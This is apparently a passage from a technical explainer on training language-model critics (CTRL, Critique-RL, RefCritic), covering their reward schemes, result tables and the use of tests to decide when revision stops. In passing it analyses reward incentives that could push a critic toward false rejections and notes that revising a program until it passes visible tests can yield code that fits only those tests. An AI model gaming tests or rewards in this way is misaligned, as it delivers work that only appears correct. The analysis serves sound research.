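### Rewarding the critic for the revision

Xie and colleagues trained a better critic with a method called CTRL. They first had Qwen2.5-Coder write critiques of programs with the help of hints based on test results. For a correct program, the hint recommended brief praise. For a program that failed every test, it recommended starting again, and for a partly correct one, it included a failed test. They then fine-tuned the model on these critiques without the hints, so that it would learn to write similar ones from the program alone.

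The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. For each draft, the critic writes eight critiques, and a fixed copy of the original model revises the draft once for each. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares it with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

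Here $R_i$ is the reward for critique $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two revisions pass, their critiques get $A = 1.73$ and become more likely, while the other six get −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the draft provides no training signal for the critic.

The table shows the results on CodeContests. Programs fixed and broken are shares of all the problems, relative to the first drafts.

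| Critic | Fixed | Broken | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.88% |
| Untrained, one round | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| Fine-tuned only, one round | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| Fully trained, one round | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| Fully trained, two rounds | 7.27% | 0.97% | 14.18% |
| Fully trained, three rounds | 8.12% | 0.85% | 15.15% |

After five rounds, 16.24% of the programs were correct. The trained critic led to more repairs and less damage, and the damage didn't build up over the rounds.

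The effect on verdicts is harder to see because Xie and colleagues appear to have swapped two labels in their results. They report F1 scores for the trained critic of 93.19 on programs that passed the tests and 45.02 on programs that failed. But only 7.88% of the first drafts passed, and a score of 93 on such a small group would mean so few errors that the score on failing programs would be above 99. With the labels exchanged, the scores are consistent with the pass rate, and together they imply the following approximate error rates.

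| Critic | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned only | 4% | 63% |
| Fully trained | 10% | 37% |

Fine-tuning seems to have made the critic much stricter, which would explain why it led the reviser to break so many correct programs. Reinforcement learning then made the critic more lenient. The final version accepted about half as many wrong programs as the untrained critic and rejected slightly more of the correct ones. About two thirds of the first drafts it accepted would still have been wrong, because wrong programs were so common.

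CTRL's reward doesn't directly penalise a wrong verdict. If the critic rejects a correct program and the program still works after revision, the critique gets a reward of 1. CTRL may therefore have improved the critic's comments more than its decisions about when to stop.

The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round and 25.5% after five. On LiveCodeBench, however, its accuracy after one round was 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained one. Programs that Qwen revised with the trained critic's help also timed out more often than first drafts did (16.6% compared with 10.5%).

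### Rewarding the verdict as well

Xi and colleagues designed Critique-RL so that training would not neglect the critic's verdicts. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging whether an answer is right. In the second, it earns 1 if the revised answer is correct and another 0.2 if its verdict is correct. A penalty also discourages it from moving too far from the first-stage critic.

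They compared this with CTRL's reward, using Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Correct without a critic | Correct with CTRL | Correct with Critique-RL | Verdict accuracy, CTRL | Verdict accuracy, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 78.1% |

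Verdicts improved on all three benchmarks, but final answers barely improved on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Both stages seem to matter, since a 3B model reached 48.6% on MATH with the full method, 47.6% without the verdict stage and 45.9% without the revision stage. During training, the critic got better at judging both correct and incorrect answers, so it didn't simply become more lenient or more severe.

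Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) show in *RefCritic* that a critic's verdicts can become more accurate without improving revisions much. They fine-tuned a 14B Qwen2.5 model on critiques with correct verdicts and tested it on problems from the AIME 2025 contest. Its verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of correct answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and its advice was vague or just restated the problem.

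They then used reinforcement learning, first with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. A second stage added a reward for useful comments. When the critic rejected a wrong answer, it could earn up to 1 more, depending on the share of eight revisions that succeeded. Accuracy after revision rose to 18.5% after the first stage and 21.2% after the second. An equally long second stage that rewarded only verdicts reached 19.6%, so the reward for useful comments added 1.6 points.

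This scheme may slightly encourage false rejection. Accepting a correct answer earns 1, but rejecting a wrong one earns $1 + r$, where $r$ is the share of successful revisions. If the critic thinks an answer has probability $q$ of being correct, rejecting it pays better whenever

$$(1-q)(1+r) > q$$

With $r = 0.2$, the critic does best to reject any answer that it estimates is less than 55% likely to be correct. With $r = 1$, the cut-off is 67%.

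Training lengthened the average critique from about 500 to 3,500 tokens, which could cancel some of the savings from better stopping in a loop with many rounds. Running the trained critic up to 64 times per answer improved its verdicts on AIME 2025 by only about 4%, and by less on another set of olympiad problems.

CTRL, Critique-RL and RefCritic all depend on tests or known answers during training. Developers can use the trained critics without them, but the critics' verdicts may be less reliable on work unlike the training problems.

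### When an external check can replace the verdict

If an easy-to-run test covers everything the task requires, the critic doesn't need to give a verdict. Revision stops when a draft passes the test, and the critic only explains how to repair drafts that fail. When Xi and colleagues used the answer key to determine which answers needed revision, every critic they compared produced better results.

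Test results can also keep a critic from damaging good work. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, when an untrained critic was given test results, the reviser broke none of the correct programs, and accuracy after one round matched that achieved with the trained critic. So where tests are available, giving their results to an ordinary critic may be much easier than training a new one.

An incomplete test is fallible, like a critic. Cho and Sun point out that a program can pass many of the visible tests and still be wrong, and that revising the program until it passes them may produce one that fits only those tests. Checking the schedule poses a similar problem. A short program can confirm that a plan reaches three people during their available hours, but it can't confirm that reaching a fourth is impossible without searching through the other possible plans.

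Software can check parts of many tasks even when no test covers the whole task. For an essay, a program can count the words and confirm that every quotation appears in the source, leaving the critic to judge the argument. Explicit criteria help the critic judge what software can't check, and a critic from a different model family is less likely to share the generator's mistakes.

The developer still has to find out which error the critic makes more often. Rajasekaran did this informally when he tuned his critic at Anthropic. A more systematic way is to have people pick out 100 good drafts and 100 faulty ones, then run the critic on all of them. If it accepts 30 of the faulty drafts, the rate at which it accepts faulty drafts in general is probably between 22% and 40%. That estimate is precise enough to show that early approval is a serious problem, but not to choose between two prompts whose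 rates differ by five percentage points.
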